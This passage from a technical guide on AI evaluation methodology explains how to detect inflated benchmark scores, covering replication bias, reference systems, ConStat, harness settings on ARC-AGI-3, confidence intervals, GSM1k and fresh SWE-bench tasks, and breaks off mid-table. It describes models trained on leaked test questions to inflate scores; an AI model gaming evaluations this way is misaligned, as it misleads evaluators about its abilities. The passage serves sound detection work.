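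The researchers then showed that the choice of images could easily change the scores. They built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same Flickr candidates and checked the labels in all three by hand. In the matched version, the average selection frequency was 0.73 and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. When the researchers took pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7, the average rose to 0.85 and models scored only 3.2 points lower. When they took the most frequently selected pictures, the average was 0.93 and models scored 2.1 points higher. An evaluator could thus get a large gap, a small one or a negative one from a single pool of candidates, regardless of what the teams being evaluated had done.

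Human solve rates might not have revealed the difference in difficulty. In a first check on CIFAR-10, the researchers found that people were not significantly less accurate on the new images, even though every classifier was less accurate on them.

### How noisy measurements made the new images harder

The ImageNet result was still puzzling because the researchers had matched selection frequencies, and by their own measurements the new images were if anything slightly easier to recognise (0.73 against 0.71 for the originals). In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to the matching itself.

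Two piles of coins illustrate the mechanism. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone who wants to match the piles flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads all ten times, which about one in a thousand will do. These coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but over the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time. The first ten flips can't reveal the mistake, because every coin that was kept landed heads on all of them.

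A selection frequency from ten workers is noisy in the same way. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr candidates were more mixed and workers tended to select them less often. A Flickr picture with a high selection frequency was therefore more likely to have benefited from luck than an ImageNet picture with the same frequency. The errors average out to zero over all the candidates, but they skew upward among those the researchers chose for their high frequencies.

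Engstrom and colleagues work this through in a simplified model. The true selection frequencies of Flickr pictures follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, those of ImageNet pictures follow one with parameters α + 1 and β, and *n* workers judge each picture. The new set then has the distribution

[n / (n + α + β)] × ImageNet distribution + [(α + β) / (n + α + β)] × Flickr distribution.

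If α and β are both 2, using ten workers produces a new set that is 71 per cent ImageNet-like and 29 per cent like unfiltered Flickr. Using forty workers raises the ImageNet-like share to 91 per cent, but it stays below 100 per cent for any finite number of workers.

To test the explanation, the researchers mixed old and new pictures in the same grids and showed each picture to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the original pictures and 80.7 per cent for the new ones, so the new pictures were harder after all. Both figures were higher than in 2019, probably because the researchers recruited more reliable workers, so they also reanalysed the 2019 data. In that data, matching with five workers per picture instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 points to 14, as their theory predicts.

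They then corrected the ImageNet drop, which averaged 11.7 points. Reweighting the new pictures to match the originals on the 40-worker readings reduced it to 5.7. Those readings are still slightly noisy, and correcting for that with the jackknife, a standard method, reduced the drop to 4.6. A fuller statistical model of the true selection frequencies gave 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By this last estimate, biased selection accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. Their estimate of the slope of the line between old and new accuracy also fell, from 1.13 before the correction to 1.01, plus or minus 0.09. This removes the evidence that each point gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new one, though a slope of about 1 still gives no clear sign that progress is levelling off.

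The remaining 3.6 points could include some test-fitting. They could also come from another selection effect that the researchers describe. Two groups of workers, years apart, had accepted the original pictures, while only one group had accepted the new ones. A triage evaluator can easily cause the same imbalance. If it drops confusing scenarios from the reused set after the dry run, the ones it keeps have passed a check that the fresh scenarios have not, and will tend to be easier.

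The coin problem can affect a triage programme too. Suppose medics answer the reused scenarios correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the evaluator wants fresh scenarios to match. The evaluator writes many candidates whose true solve rates average 60 per cent and mostly lie between 45 and 75, tries each on ten medics, and keeps those that exactly eight get right. Under a beta model like the one above, the true solve rates of the kept scenarios will average about 70 per cent, so a gap of around 10 points may appear without any fitting. With 40 medics and 32 correct answers, the average would be 76 per cent. The evaluator can detect this error by trying the kept scenarios on a second group of medics and using only that group's answers to compare the sets.

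### Reference systems

Features and human solve rates only indirectly indicate how hard a scenario is for an AI system. A more direct method is to run both sets on reference systems that are no longer updated and have never been exposed to the scenarios. The gap between a reference system's scores on the two sets estimates the difference in difficulty, and subtracting it from a team's gap gives the team's adjusted gap. If a reference system scores 75 per cent on the reused scenarios and 65 per cent on the fresh ones, a team with a 12-point gap has an adjusted gap of 2 points.

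Suitable reference systems include copies of the teams' own systems from before the dry run, and models that predate the scenarios and whose weights the evaluator can store. A commercial model that runs on its provider's computers is a poor choice because the provider may change it between rounds and the evaluator has to send the provider the secret scenarios.

Subtraction works well only if the reference system is about as able as the team's. In the CIFAR-10 results above, the best model fell by 2.9 points and the random-features model by 12.5. An evaluator who used the second as a reference for the first would get an adjusted gap of −9.6, as if the best model had somehow been fitted to the new images. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that explains the discrepancy. If a system has skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance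 σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. Raising μ moves every system down by the same amount inside the brackets, but the cost in percentage points depends on where the system started. A change in difficulty that takes one system from 83 to 72 per cent will take another from 98 to about 95.5 and a third from 50 to 36. Applying the inverse of Φ to the CIFAR-10 results shows that the best model and the random-features model both fell by about 0.45 on this scale. The new images were harder for them to the same degree, and much of the apparent robustness of the better models came from measuring in percentage points.

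With enough reference systems, an evaluator can learn the relationship between the two sets from data. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) do this in *ConStat*, a statistical test for inflated benchmark scores. They run a group of reference models on both the original benchmark and a comparison benchmark, then rank the models' scores on each. They pair the lowest score on one with the lowest on the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, and draw a smooth curve through the pairs. In symbols, the curve is

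H = F⁻¹ ∘ F_ref,

where F_ref turns a score on the comparison benchmark into a percentile among the reference models, and F⁻¹ turns that percentile into a score on the original. The estimated inflation is a model's actual score on the original minus the score that the curve predicts. To judge whether it could be chance, they repeat the calculation many times on random resamples of the models and questions.

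In their illustration, a model scores 60 per cent on the comparison benchmark, so the curve predicts it will score 37 per cent on the original. It actually scores 72 per cent, which puts the estimated inflation at 35 points. The raw gap between its two scores is only 12 points because the original benchmark is much harder. A difference in difficulty can therefore hide test-fitting as well as look like it.

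Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models that they had trained on benchmark questions or rewordings of them. They trained on only half of each benchmark so that they could use the other half to measure how much the training had inflated scores. When the comparison questions were new but of the same type, ConStat flagged 98 per cent of the models, and its estimates closely followed the true inflation. When the comparison questions were rewordings of the originals, it flagged 89 per cent of the 46 models trained on the exact text.

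ConStat assumes that a model's score on one benchmark predicts its score on the other in the same way for every kind of model. That can fail when the formats differ. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, than predicted from its score on MathQA, a multiple-choice test. The researchers suspect that the formats, rather than test-fitting, explain the gap. GSM8k lets a model write out its reasoning, which Phi-2 was specially trained to do, while MathQA required an immediate answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) accordingly describes ConStat's evidence as statistical rather than causal.

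The other main assumption is that the reference systems have not been exposed to the reused scenarios. Suppose that unexposed systems would score the same on both sets, and that a team gets 60 per cent on the fresh scenarios and 75 on the reused ones. Its true inflation is 15 points. If exposure has also raised every reference system's score on the reused scenarios by 10 points, the curve will predict 70 for the team, and the estimated inflation will be only 5 points. If exposure has raised those scores by 15 points, the estimate will be zero.

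As a safeguard, Dekoninck and colleagues tested each of their 20 reference models against the rest. When the comparison set was new questions of the same type, they found four cases of inflation, of about 3 to 8 points, in three models. They removed one of these, Mistral 7B, but kept two Llama models, accepting a less sensitive test in return for fewer false accusations. This check cannot detect exposure that all the reference models share. The 62 triage scenarios that Hu and colleagues published in 2024 would therefore be risky as a reused set, because they may be in the training data of any language model trained since then.

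A programme the size of In the Moment is unlikely to have 20 reference systems to fit a curve. With three or four, the evaluator can compare each team with the reference system closest to it in ability.

### ARC-AGI-3's public and private games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. An AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, April 2026) describes 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. According to the paper, the designers deliberately made the public games easier and gave the private ones largely different mechanics. Higher scores on the public games are therefore expected and would not be evidence of fitting.

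The foundation has since reversed its description. In its current testing policy, ARC Prize calls the public games harder than the semi-private ones and expects the semi-private score to be higher. It treats scores within 15 points of each other as in good agreement. For the older ARC-AGI-2, where it considers the two sets closely matched, it allows a difference of only 3 points.

The change affects how to interpret results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games used for the official leaderboard. Under the April description, this 5.5-point difference is to be expected. Under the current description, it is the opposite of the expected direction and might deserve investigation, although completing a single game at human efficiency adds 4 points on a set of 25.

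The foundation's tests on people do not show whether the two sets are equally hard. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. This ensures that people can solve every game, but the games can still differ in difficulty. Even among the public games, all ten players finished one while only six of twelve finished another, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Outsiders also cannot match the sets game by game, because the foundation publishes results for individual games only for the public set, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*.

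ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private games have leaked. But the gap must also narrow when systems approach full marks on both sets, as the strongest systems may now be doing.

### Running both sets under the same settings

Even two matched sets will give different scores if the evaluator runs them differently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on the benchmark. The official test software, or harness, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it,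 a method called compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

The company's article also quotes the 7.8 per cent without naming the games it came from. It gives 0.4 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5 in the same sentence, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists that model at 0.43 per cent on the semi-private set, so the 7.8 almost certainly belongs to that set too. The main scores are easy to confuse:

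| Model | Games | Settings | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official harness | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official harness | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Reasoning kept, compaction on | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Semi-private | Standard harness | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Semi-private | Provider Adapter harness | 98.6 |

The settings roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but comparing 38.3 per cent with 7.8 per cent would suggest a fivefold increase. An evaluator who used those two scores to compare the public games, as the reused set, with the semi-private games, as the fresh set, would find a gap of 30.5 points. With the official harness on both sets, the gap is 5.5 points, so the other 25 come from the settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3 per cent with a record of 30.2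 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That record appears to be a leaderboard score, in which case the two figures differ in both games and settings.

The GPT-6 Astra results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirm the effect on the semi-private games. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. How much reasoning the model is allowed to do also matters, but mainly under the Standard harness, where Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent at different effort levels. With the Provider Adapter, its scores ranged only from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent.

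ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses with clear labels. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, responding to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol results, said that using different settings for different providers may create a parity problem, but that he finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. That policy is reasonable for a leaderboard, but to measure a gap, the evaluator must run each system, including the reference systems, on both sets with the same harness, effort level, memory, tools and underlying model version. Different teams may use different settings, because each team's gap compares its system only with itself.

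Identical settings can still affect the two sets unequally. If the fresh scenarios are longer than the reused ones, a memory limit like the one in ARC-AGI-3's official harness will delete more of the record on the fresh set and lower the score there. The evaluator should log how often each limit on memory, time or number of actions takes effect on each set, and compare the counts before interpreting the gap in scores.

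## Measuring the gap and its uncertainty

Suppose a team's system passes 48 of 60 reused scenarios (80 per cent) and 39 of 60 fresh ones (65 per cent), a gap of 15 percentage points. It might have passed 36 or 43 of a different 60 fresh scenarios from the same writers, so some of the gap may be luck. Evaluators often don't report this uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

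### The gap and the adjusted gap

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from an endless supply of similar questions. A score then estimates what the system would get on the whole supply, and the standard error is the typical size of the mistake that comes from the luck of the draw. If a system passes a share p_R of n_R reused scenarios and a share p_F of n_F fresh ones, the gap and its standard error are

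G = p_R − p_F

SE(G) = √[p_R(1 − p_R)/n_R + p_F(1 − p_F)/n_F].

In the example, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20/60 + 0.65 × 0.35/60) = 0.080, or 8.0 points. The 95 per cent interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −1 to 31 points. If the evaluator repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true gap. This interval is consistent with no gap and with a very large one. For scores that are not pass or fail, such as In the Moment's alignment scores, the variance of the scores in each set replaces p(1 − p).

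The fresh set may also be harder. Suppose an unexposed reference system passes 36 of the reused scenarios and 33 of the fresh ones, a gap of 5 points. The adjusted gap and its standard error are

A = G_team − G_ref

SE(A) = √[SE(G_team)² + SE(G_ref)²].

The adjusted gap is 10 points. The adjustment removes a bias but adds the random error in the reference system's gap, which has a standard error of 9.0 points. If the four results are independent, the adjusted gap has a standard error of 12.1 points and an interval from about −14 to 34.

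Subtracting a clean model's gap is usually worthwhile. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed the answers that Dekoninck and colleagues had published with ConStat. They compared each model's score on original questions with its score on paraphrases. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases because the paraphrased endings were harder for all models. Xiao and Cheng then subtracted the clean base model's gap from the gap of each model deliberately trained on test questions. Across four benchmarks, the adjusted gap averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the leaked originals under the default settings. For two models trained only on legitimate practice questions, it averaged −1.2 points.

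The formula assumes that the two sets differ in difficulty by the same amount for the team's system as for the reference system. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) makes a similar assumption explicit. It estimates the effect of rewriting a question from a bank of never-published questions and allows that estimate to be wrong by up to a margin ρ, which widens the interval by ρ at each end. With a margin of 2 points, the interval in the example would run from −16 to 36. In one of the paper's simulations, with a true mismatch of 5 points and 800 questions in each group, intervals that allowed for no mismatch contained the true value only 44.5 per cent of the time. Adding questions would have made this worse by narrowing the intervals around the wrong value.

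### How many scenarios an evaluator needs

Before the round, the evaluator should work out how large a gap it could detect. The usual standard is 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. This means that if the gap is real the test will detect it four times in five, and if there is no gap the test will raise a false alarm one time in twenty. For two sets of equal size, the number of scenarios needed in each is

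n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_R(1 − p_R) + p_F(1 − p_F)] / (p_R − p_F)².

| True score on reused scenarios (%) | True score on fresh scenarios (%) | Scenarios needed per set |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 75 | about 1,090 |
| 80 | 70 | about 290 |
| 80 | 65 | about 135 |
| 80 | 60 | about 80 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of scenarios needed. With 60 scenarios per set, the evaluator would detect a true difference between 80 and 70 per cent only about one time in four. Whenever the evaluator did detect it, the observed gap would be exaggerated, because with so few scenarios only a gap of more than about 15 points counts as significant. The groups of 18 in the sample allocation above give even less precise estimates. If two of them scored 80 and 65 per cent, the interval around the 15-point gap would be plus or minus 29 points.

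Detecting an adjusted gap takes even more scenarios: about 690 per set for a gap of 10 points, given the pass rates in the example and four independent results. Opoku and Banahene had this problem when they audited models on 200 questions per benchmark, because their control banks of unpublished questions had only 40 to 60. They claimed an effect only if both the raw and the adjusted interval excluded zero, and this rule detected a planted ten-point advantage in only 5 to 11 per cent of audits. They recommend making the control bank at least as large as the main sample.

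Gaps of ten points or less are worth looking for. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure in a randomised experiment. It used 2,048 families of small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and a private fact that determines which is right. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the families. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task. These tasks are unusual because a model without the private fact can only guess, but the effects were real, and a comparison with 60 scenarios per set would usually have failed to detect them. For a programme like In the Moment, where DARPA wanted no more than hundreds of questions in total for a domain, even 290 per set may be too many.

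### Why reruns cannot replace new scenarios

Suppose an evaluator who can't add more scenarios runs each one ten times, and the team's system gives the same answer every time. There are now 600 results on each set, but the 540 extra ones contain no information, so the correct interval is still −1 to 31 points. If the evaluator puts 600 into the formula in place of 60, the interval wrongly shrinks to between 10 and 20 points, which makes the evidence look overwhelming.

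Miller separates the two sources of luck. If x is a system's long-run score on a question, σ² is the variance of its answers to that question, and the evaluator runs each of n questions K times, the variance of the average score is

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n,

where E(σ²) is the average of σ² over questions. Reruns reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, questions range evenly from impossible to certain, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. A second run cuts the total variance by a third and six runs cut it by five ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. New scenarios reduce both terms.

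A few reruns are still useful when a system's answers vary. *evalci*, a Python library for comparing evaluation results, comes with a warning that a model's score can change between two runs by more than the reported difference between two models (*evalci* (2026)). The evaluator should average each scenario's runs and count the scenario once. Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to steady the score. In a true-or-false version of his example, a temperature of zero turns every question into a certain pass or a certain fail. The variance per question is then 1/4, the same as for a single random answer and three times the variance left after averaging many reruns.

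### Scenarios from the same family

Scenarios from one template tend to stand or fall together. If a system misreads the way a template states survival chances, it may fail all six scenarios made from it, and those six failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Statisticians call such groups clusters. When a set has clusters of m scenarios whose results have a correlation of r within each cluster, the variance grows by a factor of about

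1 + (m − 1)r.

Suppose each set in the example has ten families of six scenarios, no family appears in both sets, and r is 0.3. The factor is then 2.5, so the 120 scenarios give only as much precision as 48 independent ones. The interval for the 15-point gap, which ran from −1 to 31, now runs from −10 to 40.

The effect on real tests can be larger. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he accounted for questions sharing a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

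If the same families appear in both sets, with new parameters in the fresh one, the evaluator can estimate the gap more precisely by calculating it within each family and averaging the results. A hard family lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out. With F families whose gaps have a standard deviation of s, the standard error is s/√F. When there are few families, s is itself uncertain, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.26 for ten families and 12.7 for two. A comparison with only two families is therefore almost useless, however many scenarios each one contains.

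Singh's experiment follows this principle. Each of its four main comparisons covered 1,024 families and used 16 answers per family from each version of the model, but he calculated the uncertainty from the families.

### Running every system on the same scenarios

The interval of −14 to 34 for the adjusted gap was calculated as if the team's results and the reference system's results were unrelated. But both systems ran on the same 120 scenarios, and a scenario that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Part of the random variation from the choice of scenarios therefore affects both systems and cancels when their results are subtracted.

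The evaluator can subtract the reference system's result from the team's on each scenario, which gives 1, 0 or −1. Suppose that the team alone passes 13 reused scenarios and the reference system alone passes 1, while on the fresh set these counts are 10 and 4. The average difference is 12/60 on the reused set and 6/60 on the fresh set, so the adjusted gap is still 10 points. The systems disagree on only 14 scenarios in each set, whereas systems with the same scores but unrelated results would disagree on about 26 reused and 29 fresh scenarios. This lowers the standard error from 12.1 to 8.3 points and narrows the interval to about −6 to 26 points. The number of scenarios needed per set to detect an adjusted gap of 10 points falls from about 690 to about 330.

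This only requires keeping the result of every scenario, not just the totals. It does not narrow the interval for the team's own gap, because the reused and fresh sets contain different scenarios.

Using several reference systems also helps, but it does not enlarge the sample of scenarios. It also adds uncertainty, because the result depends partly on which reference systems happen to be chosen. Dekoninck and colleagues found that ConStat gave reliable p-values only when it resampled the reference models as well as the questions. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect.

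### Testing several teams at once

If an evaluator tests five honest teams at the 5 per cent level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 per cent. Holm's procedure keeps this chance at or below 5 per cent. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60, the first two are below their thresholds of 0.010 and 0.0125. The third exceeds 0.0167, so the evaluator reports only two teams, although three have p-values below 0.05. Holm's procedure remains valid when the tests are related, as they are when all the teams run on the same scenarios.

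Because the teams share scenarios, their gaps are not independent evidence of test-fitting. If all five teams show a gap of about 10 points, the cause could be a fresh set that happened to be harder than the reused one.

Xiao and Cheng tested 47 public models on four benchmarks, or 188 combinations. At the 5 per cent level, chance alone would flag about nine. They counted a case only if the model's gap between original and replacement questions exceeded its peers' gap by more than the smallest detectable effect, 3.4 to 5.0 points depending on the benchmark, for both paraphrased and newly written replacements. Three cases met this criterion. Replacing the original questions with paraphrases left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.997. But Xiao and Cheng measured each model against the median of the 47, so they could not have detected inflation that all the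 models shared. The ranking may also be less reliable in a blind programme, where one team can learn much more about the test than another.

### One model for all the results

With many systems and scenarios, an evaluator can fit a single statistical model to every result. It supposes that the chance P of system i passing scenario j satisfies

log[P/(1 − P)] = θᵢ − bⱼ + δᵢRⱼ.

Here θᵢ is the system's ability and bⱼ is the scenario's difficulty. Rⱼ is 1 for a reused scenario and 0 for a fresh one, so δᵢ is the system's extra advantage on reused scenarios. Without the last term this is the Rasch model, a standard tool of school testing that Xiao and Cheng used to rank language models. To account for clustering, the evaluator can turn it into a mixed-effects model by treating each difficulty as a random draw, with one part shared by the whole family and another specific to the scenario. The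 evaluator must also set δ to zero for the reference systems. Otherwise the evaluator cannot tell whether a system has an advantage on the reused scenarios or those scenarios are simply easier.

The quantity on the left is the logarithm of the odds (passes divided by failures), which makes the comparison fairer when the reference system is weaker than the team's, as in the example. If we ignore differences between scenarios within a set, δ for the team is 0.56, with an interval from −0.54 to 1.66. This means that reuse multiplies the team's odds of passing by about 1.75 after adjustment, but the true factor could be anywhere from 0.6 to 5.3. As with the simpler formula, 60 scenarios per set are too few to determine whether reuse raises the team's odds.

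Researchers have applied a related idea to school tests. A question shows differential item functioning if it is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. In *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, Koretz and McCaffrey (2005) explored whether changes in differential item functioning could help distinguish real gains from inflated ones. They compared five American states with high gains and five with low gains in eighth-grade mathematics between 1990 and 2000.

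### GSM1k

The best-known test of this kind on language models concerns GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that has been public since 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built a matching set of new problems called GSM1k. They paid people about 180,000 dollars to write and check the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one with a specified number of steps.

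The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second group solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. This left 1,419, of which 1,375 passed a final audit. Large numbers are harder for language models, so they then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k as closely as possible. The final set had 1,205 problems.

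"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" checked in three ways how well GSM1k matches GSM8k. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group of five and succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data from before 2021 and so from before GSM8k, scored about the same on both sets. This last check is weak because both models are poor at arithmetic, and low scores on both sets leave little room for a gap.

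The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, but the leading models of the time showed little or no gap, and some of the Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. GSM8k's test set has 1,319 problems, so for a model that scores around 70 per cent, the interval on the gap is about plus or minus 3.6 points. A drop of 8 points is well outside that interval, but a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model means little, so the researchers gave more weight to patterns across a family of models than to single results. Even the models with large gaps could reason to some extent. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

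The researchers then looked for a link between the gap and memorization. They calculated the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to GSM8k's test problems. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it saw in training. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8k problems also tended to have larger gaps. The paper gives the strength of this relationship as 0.36, but calls it a rank correlation in one place and a squared correlation in another. Either way, it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test problems a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models assigned them a high probability and had hardly any gap.

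*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that imperfect matching could also produce such gaps, and proposes testing whether a classifier can tell the reused and fresh scenarios apart using features unrelated to memorisation. If it can't, the two sets are probably well matched.

A more recent audit of GSM8k found less evidence of test-fitting. Opoku and Banahene took 200 of its problems, had a language model write two new versions of each with the same numbers and answer, and tested five small open models. The gaps ranged from −2.5 to 4.5 points, and every interval included zero. This is a narrower test than GSM1k, since a model that had learned the answer to a problem could still give it when the problem was reworded.

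### Fresh twins for agent tasks

Since 2025 much of this work has moved to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. A common test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent has to change the code until certain tests pass. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,319 newer tasks from 93 projects. The agent OpenHands, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25 per cent of the new tasks.

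That 24-point gap is three times the largest in GSM1k, and chance cannot explain it. But the two sets of tasks were also selected differently, as people screened SWE-bench Verified for clear bug reports and fair tests, whereas software selected the new tasks. The choice of projects seems to matter less, since the agent solved 23.0 per cent of the new tasks from projects already in SWE-bench and 18.9 per cent of those from other projects.

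Faulty tasks could produce a gap of this size by themselves. If 30 per cent of the tasks in a fresh set reject every correct solution, a system that solves 80 per cent of sound tasks will score 56 per cent on that set, 24 points below its score on a sound set, without any test-fitting. A share of 30 per cent is realistic. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026 after an audit estimated that roughly 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

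In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried to match tasks much more closely. They paired tasks from SWE-bench Verified with bug fixes from outside SWE-bench that came from the same project and were similar in date, length and complexity. The model read each bug report and named up to three files that the fix would change. It had no tools, so this tests only one step of an agent's work. The researchers dropped 98 of the 199 pairs because at least one report gave away a correct file, and one more because both tasks concerned the same bug.

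On the remaining 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71 per cent of the benchmark tasks and 61 per cent of the comparison tasks. The gap was 10 points (interval −3 to 23), compared with 7 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (interval −7 to 21). The pairs came from only ten projects, and when the researchers averaged the gaps by project, GPT-4.1's interval widened to about −12 to 33. The comparison tasks were also public and older than GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so the model may have seen them too, which would shrink the gap.

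The formula for two unrelated sets gives almost the same interval for GPT-4.1, −3 to 23. Matching made the comparison fairer but not more precise, apparently because two bugs from the same project with reports of similar length were not much closer in difficulty for the model than two bugs chosen at random.

Other results are mixed. When *BenchChecker* (2026) removes the tasks that it classes as contaminated, the success rates of the top ten systems fall by up to 11.8 per cent of their original value on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and by up to 55.9 per cent on that of Multi-SWE-bench, which covers more programming languages. Some of this fall may have occurred because the removed tasks were easier than the rest. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) asks agents to rediscover published research findings. Within each level of difficulty, it finds that agents do not consistently score higher on tasks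 from before their model's training cutoff than on later ones. On hard tasks, OpenHands with GPT-5 averaged 31.0 on the newer ones and 22.6 on the older ones.

In 2024, GSM1k showed fairly clearly that some smaller models had gaps of several points and the best models had almost none. Agent tasks have produced much larger raw gaps, but the reused and fresh tasks were much less closely matched, and the closest match so far leaves the size of the effect uncertain. Because agent tasks are expensive, vary a great deal and come in clusters, it would be far harder to build a fresh set matched as well as GSM1k.

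### Choices to fix before seeing the scores

The study by Yang and colleagues also shows how much a result can depend on choices made after the fact. They had decided in advance that their main measure would be whether any of the model's three guesses was correct. If they had counted only the first guess, GPT-4.1's gap would have been 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30, so someone choosing the measure afterwards could have reported a significant result. The first-guess gap is no longer significant in the project-by-project analysis, which they added later and labelled as such, because the interval then runs from −5 to 33.

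An evaluator should therefore write down its plan before any team's system runs. The plan should name the scenarios in each set, the main score, the reference systems and the number of reruns. It should also state how the evaluator will group scenarios into families, whether each family or each scenario has equal weight, and how crashes and unreadable answers count. Finally, it should give the number of teams and comparisons the correction will cover, and the size of adjusted gap that would lead the evaluator to investigate.

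Plans sometimes turn out to be wrong. Opoku and Banahene first limited answers on GSM8k to 320 tokens (pieces of words), and found that this cut off 40.7 per cent of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers. They recorded an amendment to their plan, reran the model with a limit of 768 tokens, and published both results. The model's score on the public questions rose from 47.5 to 69.5 per cent, while its gap moved only from −2.5 to −4.0 points.

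## Testing sensitivity to small changes in scenario parameters

Fresh scenarios take money and expert time to write, but an evaluator can make altered copies of an old scenario with little of either. If the evaluator changes only details that should not affect the decision, a sound system's score should hardly change. The plan for In the Moment called for tools to "fuzz" scenarios, which usually means varying their details automatically.

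American car safety tests offer a physical example. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began a test that crashes only the driver's-side front corner of a car into a barrier. Manufacturers changed their designs and ratings improved. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in the driver's-side test. Only one would have earned the top rating on the passenger's side, and one would have earned the lowest. A generally weak car would have done badly on both sides, so the results suggest that some manufacturers had mainly strengthened the side they knew the institute would test.

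### Deciding which changes preserve the answer

The evaluator first lists everything in the scenario that it could change. Take the earlier question about the sergeant and the villager, where the target is an expert who tries to save as many lives as possible and the credited choice is the villager. Suppose the text also gives the sergeant's breathing rate. The list might look like this:

| Parameter | Original | Allowed values |
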